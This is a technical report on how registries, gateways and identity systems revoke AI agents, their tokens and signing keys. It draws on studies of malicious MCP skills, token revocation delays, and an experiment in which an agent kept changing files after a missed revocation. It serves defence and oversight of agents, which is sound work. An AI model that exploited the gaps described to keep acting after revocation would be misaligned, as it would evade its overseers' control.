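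Marking an entry as deleted may even make a malicious publisher's next attempt easier. In an April 2026 code review for the MCP Registry, pree-dew (2026) explained that a publisher who wants to list a server's web address under a new name must first mark the old entry as deleted. This rule is convenient for an honest publisher renaming a server, but if it also applied after a takedown, the moderators' action would free the malicious address for reuse. The registry should therefore keep addresses that moderators removed for malware on a blocked list. The same review mentions entries moving from "deleted" back to "active", so the registry also needs to ensure that only moderators can restore entries that moderators removed.

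Comparing content would catch some of what name checks miss. Liu and colleagues traced 85 of the 157 malicious skills they studied to a single publisher who imitated a different brand each time but reused the same 26 lines of text. They suggest scanning for such similarities when someone submits a skill. This would have caught the whole campaign with little effort, although the next attacker could use a language model to reword every copy. With remote agents, the registry has no access to the code and would have to compare addresses, keys and descriptions.

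### Flagging, hiding or erasing an entry

| Action | People searching the index | Other catalogues | Evidence for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Find the entry with a warning | Can copy the warning | Stays public |
| Hide | Don't find it in ordinary searches | Learn of it if the status stays readable | Stays with the registry, and sometimes public |
| Erase | Don't find it | May keep an old copy, with no explanation | Disappears unless someone saved it |

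Flagging suits cases where moderators are unsure or where existing users need an explanation. It is weak protection against malware, because software that installs things automatically may ignore a warning. Erasing an entry, however, can make it harder to investigate. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible while Xiong and Zhang were studying it, and they could continue only because they had kept a copy. A user trying to work out whether an installed skill was malicious would have had the same difficulty.

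Hiding an entry from searches but leaving its status readable is usually the best choice for malware. The MCP Registry's "deleted" status comes close to this, despite its name. It would be more useful if it included a reason, since users should respond very differently to a server that stole their email than to one that stopped working.

Moderators also have to decide how much to remove. According to ClawHub's moderator instructions, which Tessl has republished, they can permanently revoke one version of a skill and make an earlier safe version the latest. That would be the right response to an attack like the one on LiteLLM, whose honest maintainers had lost control of a token. It would have been wrong for postmark-mcp, because users returned to version 1.0.15 would still have had a tool from the person who had just stolen their email. In such cases moderators should ban the account, which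 on ClawHub also hides all of its skills.

PyPI can quarantine a package before anyone has confirmed that it is malicious. Socket, a software security company, describes quarantine as a status for suspicious packages while administrators investigate. In the telnyx case, reports from a group of trusted researchers triggered it automatically. Automatic quarantine would suit the MCP Registry well, because it needs little staff time and moderators can reverse it if the reporters were wrong. The registry could remain permissive about quality and still hide suspected malware within minutes of a credible report.

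## The case for blocking agents where they act

Even if a registry hid malware within minutes, the invoicing agent could keep sending 10 requests a second, because it already holds its customers' tokens and their accounting systems don't consult the index. Supporters of blocking agents where they act conclude that a revocation matters only once those systems refuse the agent's requests. Refusing requests works against a malicious agent, a hijacked one and a thief with a copied token, and a customer can do it without help from the supplier or the index.

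This definition of success is hard to dispute, but one system usually records the revocation and several others have to enforce it. The standards that connect them can confirm that a message arrived without confirming that anything has stopped.

### Why a revoked token can keep working

OAuth access tokens come in two forms. A reference token is a random string, so the accounting system has to look up its permissions with the authorization server. If the server deletes its record, the agent's next request fails. A self-contained token carries the permissions, the expiry time and the server's signature, so the accounting system checks it without contacting the server. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis from the security company ERNW, points out that OAuth's standard revocation request informs only the authorization server. A customer's accounting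 system can therefore keep accepting a self-contained token after the customer has successfully revoked it.

Microsoft Entra ID, a directory where companies manage accounts and permissions, issues self-contained tokens. An administrator can disable an account and cancel its refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. But an access token the program already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes, long enough for the invoicing agent to make 54,000 requests.

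*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool or a company's login service to revoke all of a user's tokens with a single request. The authorization server must revoke the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate existing access tokens, though Parecki recognises that this may be impossible if they are self-contained. A server can report success without invalidating the access tokens, and the success code means only that revocation has begun.

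The server can choose to send a second notice once it has finished. Even then, *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu and colleagues, observes that "finished" refers to the issuer's side, and no gateway has to confirm that it now refuses the tokens. The request also names a user, not an agent. If an employee had authorised the invoicing agent, a customer that used this request to stop the agent would also log the employee out on every device. Parecki submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual, and it lapsed at the end of August 2026 with no formal standing.

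### Pushing revocations to the services

In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation published final versions of two standards that let an issuer tell services about a revocation as soon as it happens. One of them, the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), covers delivery, as Tulshibagwale (2025) explains in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*. A sender, such as the customer's login service, and a receiver, such as the customer's accounting system, agree on which events to exchange and about whom. The sender then transmits short signed messages called security event tokens. *Shared Signals Framework* (Tulshibagwale, 2023), an earlier draft, supports both push, where the sender delivers each message, and polling, where the receiver asks for new ones.

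The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what the messages mean. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, list eight kinds of event and intend them for "human or robotic users", so agents fit without an extension. Three are especially useful for cutting off an agent:

- **Session revoked** identifies a session that the receiver should no longer honour. The sender can describe the session by a combination of user, device and organisation if it has no session number.
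- **Credential change** can report that an issuer has revoked a certificate, and can include the certificate's serial number.
- **Risk level change** reports that someone or something has moved between low, medium and high risk. A gateway could respond by restricting the invoicing agent to routine filing before anyone has decided to revoke its token.

Each message can carry both the time of the change and the time when the sender signed the message. Logging both times at the gateway shows how long a revocation took to leave the issuer. In the profile's sample message for a revoked session, which is an illustration and not a measurement, the times are 168 seconds apart. An agent making 10 requests a second would make 1,680 requests during that delay.

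The receiver decides what to do with an event, and products may not support every kind. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that need to work together. It covers revoked sessions, credential changes and device compliance, but a product doesn't have to support all three. Gateway buyers should therefore ask which events make the gateway refuse requests.

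Pushing revocation notices to services avoids the repeated downloads that status lists require. It also suits a single company better than a public index like NANDA's, because the company's login service already has a record of the services it must notify.

### How quickly Microsoft's services respond

Microsoft has used push revocation, which it calls continuous access evaluation, since a public preview in 2020. Entra notifies a service when, for example, an administrator disables an account or resets its password. Microsoft first tried shorter token lifetimes but found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". This is evidence against relying on quick expiry alone, although it comes from software that people use, and frequent renewal isn't an annoyance for agents. With push revocation in place, Microsoft lengthened token lifetimes to as much as 28 hours.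 It aims for revocation in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

ERNW tested this from the outside by triggering each documented event three times at four Microsoft services and sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused. The times below are for user accounts, and three trials are too few for precise estimates. The last column shows what an agent working at the invoicing agent's rate could do in that time.

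| Where the agent presents its token | Time until refusal | Most requests |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint Online or Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds | 400 |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| A service without push, ordinary token | Up to 90 minutes | 54,000 |
| A service with push, 28-hour token, no event that triggers a notice | Up to 28 hours | 1,008,000 |

Checks on the network a request comes from took effect at once in every trial. If a company allows access only from certain networks, the service already has a copy of that rule and can apply it to the next request without waiting for a message. This would be very effective against a thief who copied a token and used it from another network, even before anyone noticed the theft.

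Push revocation's coverage is much weaker than its speed. Insinuator reports that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources ERNW could check, about 4.5%, supported it. Major services such as Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, showed no sign of supporting it. Outside companies have no public interface for adding it to their own services. If the invoicing agent's customers used another company's accounting system with Entra tokens, push revocation would not normally reach that system.

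Even when a service supports push, a program gets a revocable token only if it asks for one. A thief with a copied refresh token could ask for an ordinary token instead, unless the company had tied the refresh token to a device. ERNW also notes that the documented events don't include removing a role. A customer that withdrew the agent's permission to change bank details but left the agent's account enabled might therefore have to wait for the token to expire.

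For software accounts, support is narrower still. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, push works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface to data such as email and files, and developers must opt in. Entra sends a notice when an administrator disables or deletes an application's account, or when the application becomes high risk. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that lets an administrator trigger the revocation by marking an application as compromised. The command works only if the application has already obtained the right kind of token.

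### The six stages of a completed revocation

ERNW could observe when a service started refusing requests but not what happened between Entra and the service. Liu and colleagues built their own complete system so they could observe every step. Their 2026 study precisely defines the six stages of a revocation, labeled C0 to C5.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
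| C1, queued | The sender has saved a signed notice for delivery |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the notice arrived |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it permanently |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has installed the refusal and issued a receipt |
| C5, effect prevented | No protected action from any of those gateways has taken effect during a set period |

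A revocation is complete only if C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on a list fixed in advance. C1 to C3 show progress but not whether the revocation is complete, because the records up to C3 can look the same whether or not every gateway received it.

C5 needs its own evidence because a gateway's log may not match what happened behind it. If a customer revoked the invoicing agent's token, C4 would mean that every gateway had confirmed that it was refusing the token. To establish C5, the customer would also have to check the accounting system to confirm that no invoice or bank detail had changed.

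The researchers rented 16 hosts from Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, spread over three data-centre zones. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source login server that supports SSF), Keycloak's database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that generated the agent's calls, and a controller that could break one network path.

In each round, the researchers opened a session, logged it out and let Keycloak push the revocation to both receivers. They then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call that got through created a real file or database row, so the researchers could count effects directly instead of relying on the gateways' logs. They did this 30 times, in blocks that each included a normal delivery, a broken one and a recovery.

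The controller broke the delivery by cutting only the path from the second receiver to its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls in every block, and all 112 took effect. The gateways refused every call after a normal delivery, and again after the controller restored the path.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on a second set of 16 hosts and got the same counts. Each run let through 3,360 calls in total (30 × 112).

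The 112 calls are 49.78% of the total, but that share depends on the test's layout and is not an incident rate. If only two gateways had been behind the broken path, 56 calls would have got through, or about 25%. The second run matched the first, which confirms that the system behaves predictably, but the 60 blocks are not 60 independent estimates. Nobody has measured how often such a handoff breaks in practice.

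### An agent that chooses its own next call

A real agent might give up after a refusal or try another route, which replaying a fixed list of calls can't show. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an existing agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks with real tools, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They revoked its session just after its first tool call, before it saw the result, and then let it choose its next steps.

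With normal delivery, the agent made 31 later calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. With the handoff broken, it made 344 later calls, all of which went through, and they changed files or database records 145 times. Three runs with normal delivery and two with the broken handoff ended before any later call. In the others, the agent made about two later calls per run when the gateways refused them and about 19 when they didn't.

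Refusal seems to stop this agent quickly, which is reassuring for hijacks by careless instructions, but the result may be weak evidence about agents under an attacker's control. The agent was also not very good at its work, completing its task in only 4 of 60 runs. The experiment is good evidence that a live agent will keep changing things through a gateway that missed a revocation, but not of how much damage a capable agent would do.

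Liu and colleagues also tested simpler definitions of "complete" on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it wrongly approved the other seven. Requiring a receipt from every gateway still wrongly approved five, including cases where an action had already taken effect. The full six-stage test made no mistakes. Because the researchers designed both the test and the cases, the results show ways that simpler definitions can fail but don't measure how often those failures occur.

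For a customer with eight gateways, collecting receipts would take little time. On a single machine, the researchers' monitor took 3.8 seconds to save receipts from 1,024 gateways and a few milliseconds to evaluate the result. The maker of a gateway product that reports only "revocation delivered" could therefore add receipt collection fairly easily.

### A gateway that no message can reach

Liu and colleagues treat it as a firm limit that no protocol can make a gateway act on a revocation it hasn't received if the gateway stays cut off. A second delivery method helps only if it draws on a separate record. In their tests, Keycloak counted a pushed notice as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, and would not have offered it again to a receiver that polled. The researchers suggest keeping a notice pending until the gateways' receipts arrive, or giving gateways another source they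 can read themselves.

Researchers compared ten such arrangements in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. When someone suppressed the messages to a fifth of the gateways, pushing each revocation and repairing missed deliveries by an independent route let through an average of 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways polled a signed log. When the suppression reached half the gateways, repair needed 9.5 messages per gateway, exceeding the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance, while polling stayed within it. Repair still looks much better for an agent that can move money, since an extra message or two matters far less than a forbidden call.

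If a gateway is completely unreachable, the customer has two options. The first is a rule, installed beforehand, that makes the gateway refuse all agents when it has received nothing from the issuer for, say, 30 seconds. The invoicing agent could then make at most 300 more requests, but a network fault would also stop legitimate agents. Short-lived tokens work in much the same way. The second option is to have the accounting system reject everything that comes through the gateway.

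The six-stage test covers only the gateways on its list, and nobody has a list of every gateway that accepts an agent from a public index. Each customer can confirm that its own gateways refuse the invoicing agent, but neither the index nor the supplier can confirm that every gateway does.

### Which agents should lose authority

Getting a refusal to every gateway is of little use if it names the wrong agents. When one agent's permission to use another ends, some agents further down the chain should lose their authority and others shouldn't. *VERA*, which shares two authors with the six-stage study, treats this as a question about paths. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the supplier. Withdrawing a delegation should therefore cut off exactly those agents whose every chain ran through it. In symbols, if *G*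 is the whole graph of delegations and *e* is the one withdrawn, the agents to cut off are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

where "reach" means every agent that some chain connects to a starting point. A computer can find them by tracing the chains twice, once with the delegation and once without it.

The first of the two small graphs in *VERA* shows how a cascade can cut off too many agents. As in the earlier example, the supplier's invoicing and payroll agents share an agent for currency conversion, which uses another agent to look up exchange rates. The supplier withdraws the invoicing agent's delegation to the currency agent. A cascade that follows every link downwards cuts off both the currency agent and the exchange-rate agent, and payroll stops. But both still have authority through the payroll agent, so neither should be cut off.

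The second graph has only one chain. The invoicing agent delegates to the currency agent, which delegates to another company's exchange-rate agent. When the supplier withdraws the first delegation, the currency and exchange-rate agents should both lose their authority. If the cascade covers only the supplier's own systems, it cuts off the currency agent but misses the exchange-rate agent, which keeps working without valid permission.

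If a system works out the effect of each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it can miss agents that lose authority only when several delegations are withdrawn together. In the first graph, if the supplier withdraws only the invoicing agent's delegation or only the payroll agent's, no agent loses authority. If it withdraws both, the currency and exchange-rate agents have no chain left, but combining the two separate results would cut off neither. This shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 random tests. Removing the first delegation from the graph before working out the second avoids the error.

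The researchers ran workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, to see how often such structures occur. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times. In 13 of the 25, some agent received authority from more than one other agent, and 8 involved sharing between organisations. They then withdrew 1,960 delegations, one at a time.

| Rule for cutting off agents | Correct withdrawals | What it gets wrong |
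|---|---|---|
| *VERA*'s path rule | 100% | Nothing, by definition |
| Full cascade | 35.7% | Cuts off agents that have another source of authority |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | Misses agents in other organisations |

The path rule's perfect score means little, because the researchers used that rule to decide which answers were correct. The other rules' failures are more informative. In the 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, the full cascade cut it off every time. The cascade within one organisation missed somebody in all 880 cases where the effects crossed a boundary. But the researchers chose the workflows, and the 20 repeats mainly tested whether the software was stable. They also checked 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and found 47 graphs. In 31 of these, a component had more than one parent, but the graphs show how the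 programs route work, not who authorised whom.

A gateway at another company must also be able to check the result. In *VERA*, the operator of each agent signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. The revocation arrives with an intact chain for each surviving agent and the signed list for each of the others, so the gateway can check the result without contacting a central service. This took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents and happens once per revocation. The check rejected all 760 forged or incomplete revocations in the LangGraph test. It would not catch an operator who signed false lists, and it doesn't deliver the revocation, so the six-stage problem still applies to delivery.

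The path rule fits a change of business arrangements much better than a hijack. If a poisoned document had taken over the currency agent, the supplier would not want the agent to keep working just because payroll still vouched for it. The supplier should then revoke the agent itself rather than just one delegation to it. *VERA* accepts this for stolen keys. The rule would also need changing wherever two parties must both approve an agent, because losing either approval should be enough to stop it.

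### Disabling an agent in a company directory

Large companies can already do some of this through the directory that issues their agents' tokens. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, each agent has an identity, and a blueprint is a template for creating many similar identities. Microsoft gives the example of a company with separate sales assistants for North America, South America and other markets. An administrator can disable one assistant, or all of them at once through their blueprint.

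Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes two ways to block agents in a tenant, which is one organisation's part of Entra. An administrator can disable a single agent, which stops it from getting new tokens but keeps its record, so the administrator can investigate and later turn it back on. In a wider emergency, an administrator can refuse tokens to every agent in the tenant by setting a Conditional Access policy, a rule that Entra applies when something asks for a token. Separate policies cover people who sign in to agents and agents that have their own user accounts.

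Deleting a blueprint is a poor way to respond to an incident. Entra removes the agents made from it in a background task, which according to Microsoft may run hours or days later. An administrator who disables the blueprint first doesn't have to depend on that task.

If the invoicing agent's customers used Entra, any one of them could disable the agent in its own tenant without affecting the others. A supplier that shared one blueprint with many customers could disable it "in all tenants", a new option recorded in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Entra Diff's log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Of the controls discussed here, this is the closest to a single switch for a widely used agent, though only for customers of one directory. Sharing a blueprint also makes it a valuable target. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint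 can use every agent made from it, in any tenant.

The directory's reach ends in several places:

- **Tokens already issued.** Disabling an agent stops new tokens. Microsoft's page on push revocation for software accounts covers only requests to Microsoft Graph and doesn't mention agent identities. Elsewhere, an administrator should assume that an existing token works until it expires.
- **Agents acting for a signed-in user.** When an agent exchanges a user's token for one of its own, Entra treats the user as the subject. According to Entra Diff, a policy aimed at agent identities does not apply to this traffic, so the administrator needs one that covers the user.
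- **Older agents.** Earlier versions of Microsoft's own tools created agents as ordinary applications. A policy that blocks all agent identities misses them. Microsoft began moving some of these agents automatically in September 2026.
- **Credentials from other issuers.** Entra can refuse to issue its own tokens, but it can't withdraw a password or access key that another company gave the agent.

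Some detection also happens after the fact. Microsoft lists six kinds of suspicious agent behaviour that Entra looks for, such as a sudden increase in sign-ins or attempts to reach unfamiliar resources, and describes them all as offline detections. An administrator can respond by confirming that the agent is compromised or by disabling it.

An administrator can also leave blocking off by mistake. Microsoft's instructions for the blocking policies end by creating each policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked but lets everything through. This is normally good advice, because a policy for all agents can stop a lot of legitimate work. But an administrator who followed the steps during an incident and forgot to turn on enforcement would block nothing.

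Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, object to relying on gateways and policies because an agent can gain unintended powers if an operator misconfigures a policy. They propose signing the limits into the agent's credential when the issuer creates it, so that no later policy can extend them. For the invoicing agent, a credential that never allowed changes to bank details would have prevented the worst outcome of a hijack, even at a gateway that had missed the revocation. But the hijacked agent could still file false invoices, because its job requires permission to file invoices, and only a gateway that refused its requests would stop that.

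## What happens when a signing key is compromised

Gateways decide which agents to refuse by reading signed tokens, status lists and notices, so they depend on the keys that sign them. If a thief can use one of these keys, documents the thief signs pass the same checks as legitimate ones, and revoking the key affects both.

| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | Who can revoke it | Honest agents cut off | How control returns |
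|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Requests, delegations and, in some systems, the agent's metadata document | The issuer of its certificate, or each customer separately | That agent and any helpers that rely on it | New key and certificate |
| Issuer's | Credentials for any agent, and status lists | An authority above the issuer, or customers who stop accepting it | Every agent the issuer has certified | New issuer key, then new credentials for all of them |
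| Registry's | Index records for any listed agent | Nobody above it, so clients must replace the public key they hold | Every listed agent, for customers who need to look it up | New key sent through a separate channel, then new signatures on every record |

A stolen signing key defeats a common protection against copied tokens. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that services send each caller a random challenge, which the agent must sign within 30 seconds. This stops a thief who has only the agent's token, but one who has its key can sign every challenge.

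An issuer's key is worth far more to a thief, who could use the auditor's key to certify any number of malicious agents as safe to handle payments. If the auditor had certified 40 agents, customers who stopped trusting the key would have to reject all 40, although none had done anything wrong. The auditor could restore them only after working out which certifications it had signed itself.

A registry's key is the hardest to replace, because clients use it to check everything else. Fernandez states that ACP offers no cryptographic guarantees if the public key that participants start from is false. Clients would have to get the new key some other way, such as through a software update. *OpenAgenet* reduces this risk by giving registrars their own keys, separate from the root platform's. The root platform issues each registrar a credential that authorises it. If someone steals a registrar's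 key, the root platform can withdraw that credential without replacing its own key.

### Which earlier signatures still count

If a company revokes a signing key on 14 March, its partners have to decide what to do with documents signed with that key and dated 3 March. The signer writes the date in a document, so a thief who has the key can write any date. If partners accept everything dated before the revocation, they will accept any backdated forgeries. They can avoid this by rejecting everything signed with the key, but they will then lose genuine records.

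*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a design called Sello, in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt for what the agent did, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. The log adds its own time to each entry. If a service's key is compromised, the registry of service keys publishes a revocation time, and owners reject any receipt that the log recorded at or after that time, regardless of the date inside the receipt.

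Suppose a customer's accounting system signs receipts for the invoicing agent. A thief copies the system's key on 10 March, and the customer revokes it at 9:00 on 14 March.

| Receipt | Date written in it | Time in the log | If owners trust the written date | Under Sello's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3 March | 3 March | Accept | Accept |
| Forged before the revocation | 5 March | 12 March | Accept | Accept |
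| Forged after the revocation | 5 March | 15 March | Accept | Reject |
| Genuine but logged late | 14 March, 8:59 | 14 March, 9:01 | Accept | Reject |

Under this rule, owners reject the forgery of 15 March, which the thief could otherwise repeat for years. They still accept the one from 12 March, and Figuera acknowledges that forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation pass. If the customer knew when the theft happened, it could ask for an earlier revocation time of 10 March. Owners would then reject the 12 March forgery along with four days of genuine receipts, and the customer would have to check the receipts from those days against its accounts and sign the genuine ones again.

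Honest receipts can arrive late because Figuera lets services submit them in the background, so agents don't have to wait for the log. Owners may also learn of a revocation late, since they can keep a copy of the key registry for 24 hours. This delay does less harm than a late revocation at a gateway, because an owner can recheck a receipt the next day and get the right answer.

The method depends on the times the log records. Someone who stole the log's key might also try to backdate entries, but independent witnesses countersign the log as it grows and could detect this. A bigger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

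ACP takes the opposite approach to tokens. It checks a token when somebody presents it, so once a verifier knows that a key is revoked, it rejects every token signed with that key. This is right for permissions, because an honest agent can ask for a new token, but it works badly for records, because nobody can witness last week's invoice again. Yet in ACP a company signs its tokens and its audit ledger with the same key, and Fernandez writes that revocation invalidates "all artifacts signed with it". Read literally, this would invalidate the company's signatures on its past ledger entries just when investigators needed them. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so partners who had kept an old fingerprint could still detect changes to earlier entries. Sello's rule would be a useful addition to ACP.

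### Planned and emergency rotation

Replacing a key is called rotation. In a planned rotation, the old key is still safe, and the owner wants nobody to notice the change. ACP lets a company's old and new keys both work for up to seven days, which gives partners time to fetch the new one. Sello's service keys have no such limit, and owners can keep using an old public key to check the receipts it covers.

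If a signing key is stolen, an overlap gives the thief more time to use it. At the invoicing agent's usual rate, seven days is enough for about 6 million requests. ACP's emergency rotation therefore has no overlap, and every verifier rejects the old key as soon as it learns of the revocation. Honest agents whose tokens depend on that key also stop working until they get new tokens. The company could prepare those tokens before announcing the revocation, but the thief could keep using the old key in the meantime.

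Fernandez calls the time between a key's compromise and its revocation an "irrecoverable exposure interval". During that time, the thief can issue tokens that nobody can distinguish from real ones. Revoking the key makes those tokens useless, but even an instant rotation can't reverse actions that services have already completed. If the thief used a forged token to redirect a payment on 11 March, revoking the key on 14 March would not bring the money back.

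The exposure lasts longer than Fernandez's definition suggests, because ACP's verifiers accept the old key until the revocation reaches them. Fernandez leaves it to each company to shorten the exposure through monitoring and through audit logs from the hardware that holds its keys.

The choice between the two kinds of rotation is hardest when an owner doesn't know whether anyone has taken the key. An unnecessary emergency rotation interrupts legitimate work for a few hours, but keeping a stolen key valid during an overlap can do much more harm. When in doubt about a key that can authorise payments, owners should usually assume it has been stolen.

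### Heartbleed: many new certificates, few revocations

In April 2014, much of the web faced this choice because of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, which many websites used for encryption. An attacker could read up to about 64 kilobytes of a server's memory with each malformed message, and could sometimes obtain the private key by sending many of them. OpenSSL didn't log these messages, so owners couldn't tell whether anyone had attacked them. By one estimate, up to 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable. Their owners needed to fix the software, get a certificate for a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

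*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, examined 628,692 certificates from the million most popular domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87% of them. Owners had not revoked 60% of the certificates they did replace.

Netcraft's *Heartbleed certificate revocation tsunami yet to arrive* explains that if a site replaces its certificate without revoking the old one, a thief who has the old key can keep impersonating the site. The researcher Dumitraș (2014) thought many administrators hadn't understood this.

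People caused most of the delay. Revocations peaked at 3,900 an hour on the day of the announcement, and Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh* counted more than 80,000 in the first eight days, but the rate fell sharply at weekends. Certificate authorities published revocations reasonably quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 95% of revocation lists had been updated within the previous 24 hours.

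Agent operators might do better than website operators, since many already renew credentials automatically. But automatic renewal could issue a new certificate and leave the old one valid, as happened on the web. A registry could avoid this by revoking the old certificate whenever it issues a replacement, unless the operator marks the rotation as planned. The old certificate would then be revoked even if the operator forgot to request it.

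### DigiNotar: an issuer that could not list its forgeries

In 2011 an intruder took control of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers around the world trusted. Most of the dates below come from *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT. The dates when browsers began checking the forged Google certificate and when DigiNotar revoked it come from the SANS Internet Storm Center.

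| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's outer network |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part that contains the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first forged certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the breach and then revokes the forgeries it knows about |
| 4 August | Browsers begin checking a forged certificate for Google's websites |
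| 28 August | Somebody posts that certificate publicly |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes it |
| 1 September | A change to DigiNotar's status server blocks the remaining forgeries |

DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate 41 days after detecting the breach. By the end of July it believed the intrusion was under control. Meanwhile, attackers were using the certificate to intercept traffic between Google and its users. DigiNotar's status server received queries about the certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent such queries.

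A status list can include only certificates that the issuer knows about. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 forged DigiNotar certificates but couldn't rule out others, because the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers, which also held most of the logs, and had tampered with the records. DigiNotar's software may also have been able to produce forgeries with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine certificates, so listing a forgery by its serial number could have revoked the genuine certificate too.

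Every certificate from the affected authorities therefore became suspect. The rules required DigiNotar to revoke them all, and software makers to remove the authorities from their trusted lists. The Dutch government used some of the certificates for its online services. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, the breach effectively shut down DigiNotar's certificate business. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* notes that an independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year.

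The private keys were stored in a hardware security module, but the intruder controlled servers that could send it signing requests, and so could use any key while it was active. Some servers signed revocation lists automatically, so the keys they used must have been active at those times. An issuer that signs a new status list every five minutes would face the same problem if it used the same key to issue credentials. It should sign status lists with a separate key that cannot issue credentials, and keep the issuing key inactive when it isn't needed.

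Agent registries could also limit the damage with a public log of every credential, kept on machines that the issuer doesn't control. If customers refused any credential missing from the log, a thief would have to record each forgery publicly. The issuer would then have a complete list of credentials to check and revoke, although the log wouldn't prevent forgery. Honest agents whose credentials were logged before the intrusion might be able to keep them.

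### Recovery keys, and owners who lose every key

After a signing key is stolen, both the owner and the thief hold it. If a registry lets anyone who can sign with that key replace it, the thief can switch the agent to a new key that only the thief holds and lock the owner out.

Owners can prevent this by committing to a recovery key in advance. When the supplier registers the invoicing agent, it generates a second key pair, stores the private key offline, and publishes a fingerprint of the public key. The registry will accept a change of key only if the request includes the public key that matches the fingerprint and is signed with the corresponding private key. A thief with the everyday key can't supply that signature. The request also includes the fingerprint of the next recovery key. KERI, an identity system that uses this method, calls it pre-rotation.

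The commitment must be made before the theft, and an entry in a transparency log can prove that it was. It fails if the supplier keeps both private keys on the same computer. It establishes who may choose the new key but doesn't shorten the time the thief can use the old one.

If the supplier loses every key, it can't sign a request to replace them. Under the Agent Name Service, which ties names to domains, it could get new certificates by showing that it still controls its domain. This makes recovery easier for the owner, but someone who has hijacked the domain could get certificates the same way.

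ACP calculates an agent's identifier from its public key, so a new key produces a new identifier. The supplier would have to register the agent again, and customers would have to issue permissions to the new identifier. The agent's reputation records would still refer to the old identifier. Registry staff could check the supplier's company documents and link the two entries, but an impostor could also claim to have lost the key. The registry would also need to delist the old entry, because the supplier could no longer sign a request to withdraw it.

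In Sello, an owner who loses the private key for decrypting receipts can never read the old ones, even after registering again. Figuera's first version of the system has no backup arrangement.

### When an algorithm fails

A weakness in a signature algorithm could affect every key that uses it, including keys that nobody has stolen. Replacing a key with another that uses the same algorithm wouldn't help. An attacker might also be able to forge revocation notices.

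On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US agencies had also said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum standards, starting with high-risk systems.

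The announcement doesn't reveal whether the weaknesses affect signatures. If a registry did have to replace every signature, it would need to work in roughly this order:

1. **Find them all.** The NSA's advice includes making an inventory of public-key algorithms, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. In *OpenAgenet*, the inventory would cover identity documents, credentials, signed requests, resource packages and proofs of publication. Other registries would add status lists, transparency logs and the public keys built into clients' software.
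2. **Update the software that checks signatures.** Otherwise the first honest agents to switch would lose their connections.
3. **Replace the keys from the top down.** The registry's key comes first, then the issuers' and then the agents'. Owners need some proof of identity besides the weakened signature, or an attacker could forge their requests for new keys.
4. **Sign everything again.** This includes every current index record, metadata document, credential and status list.
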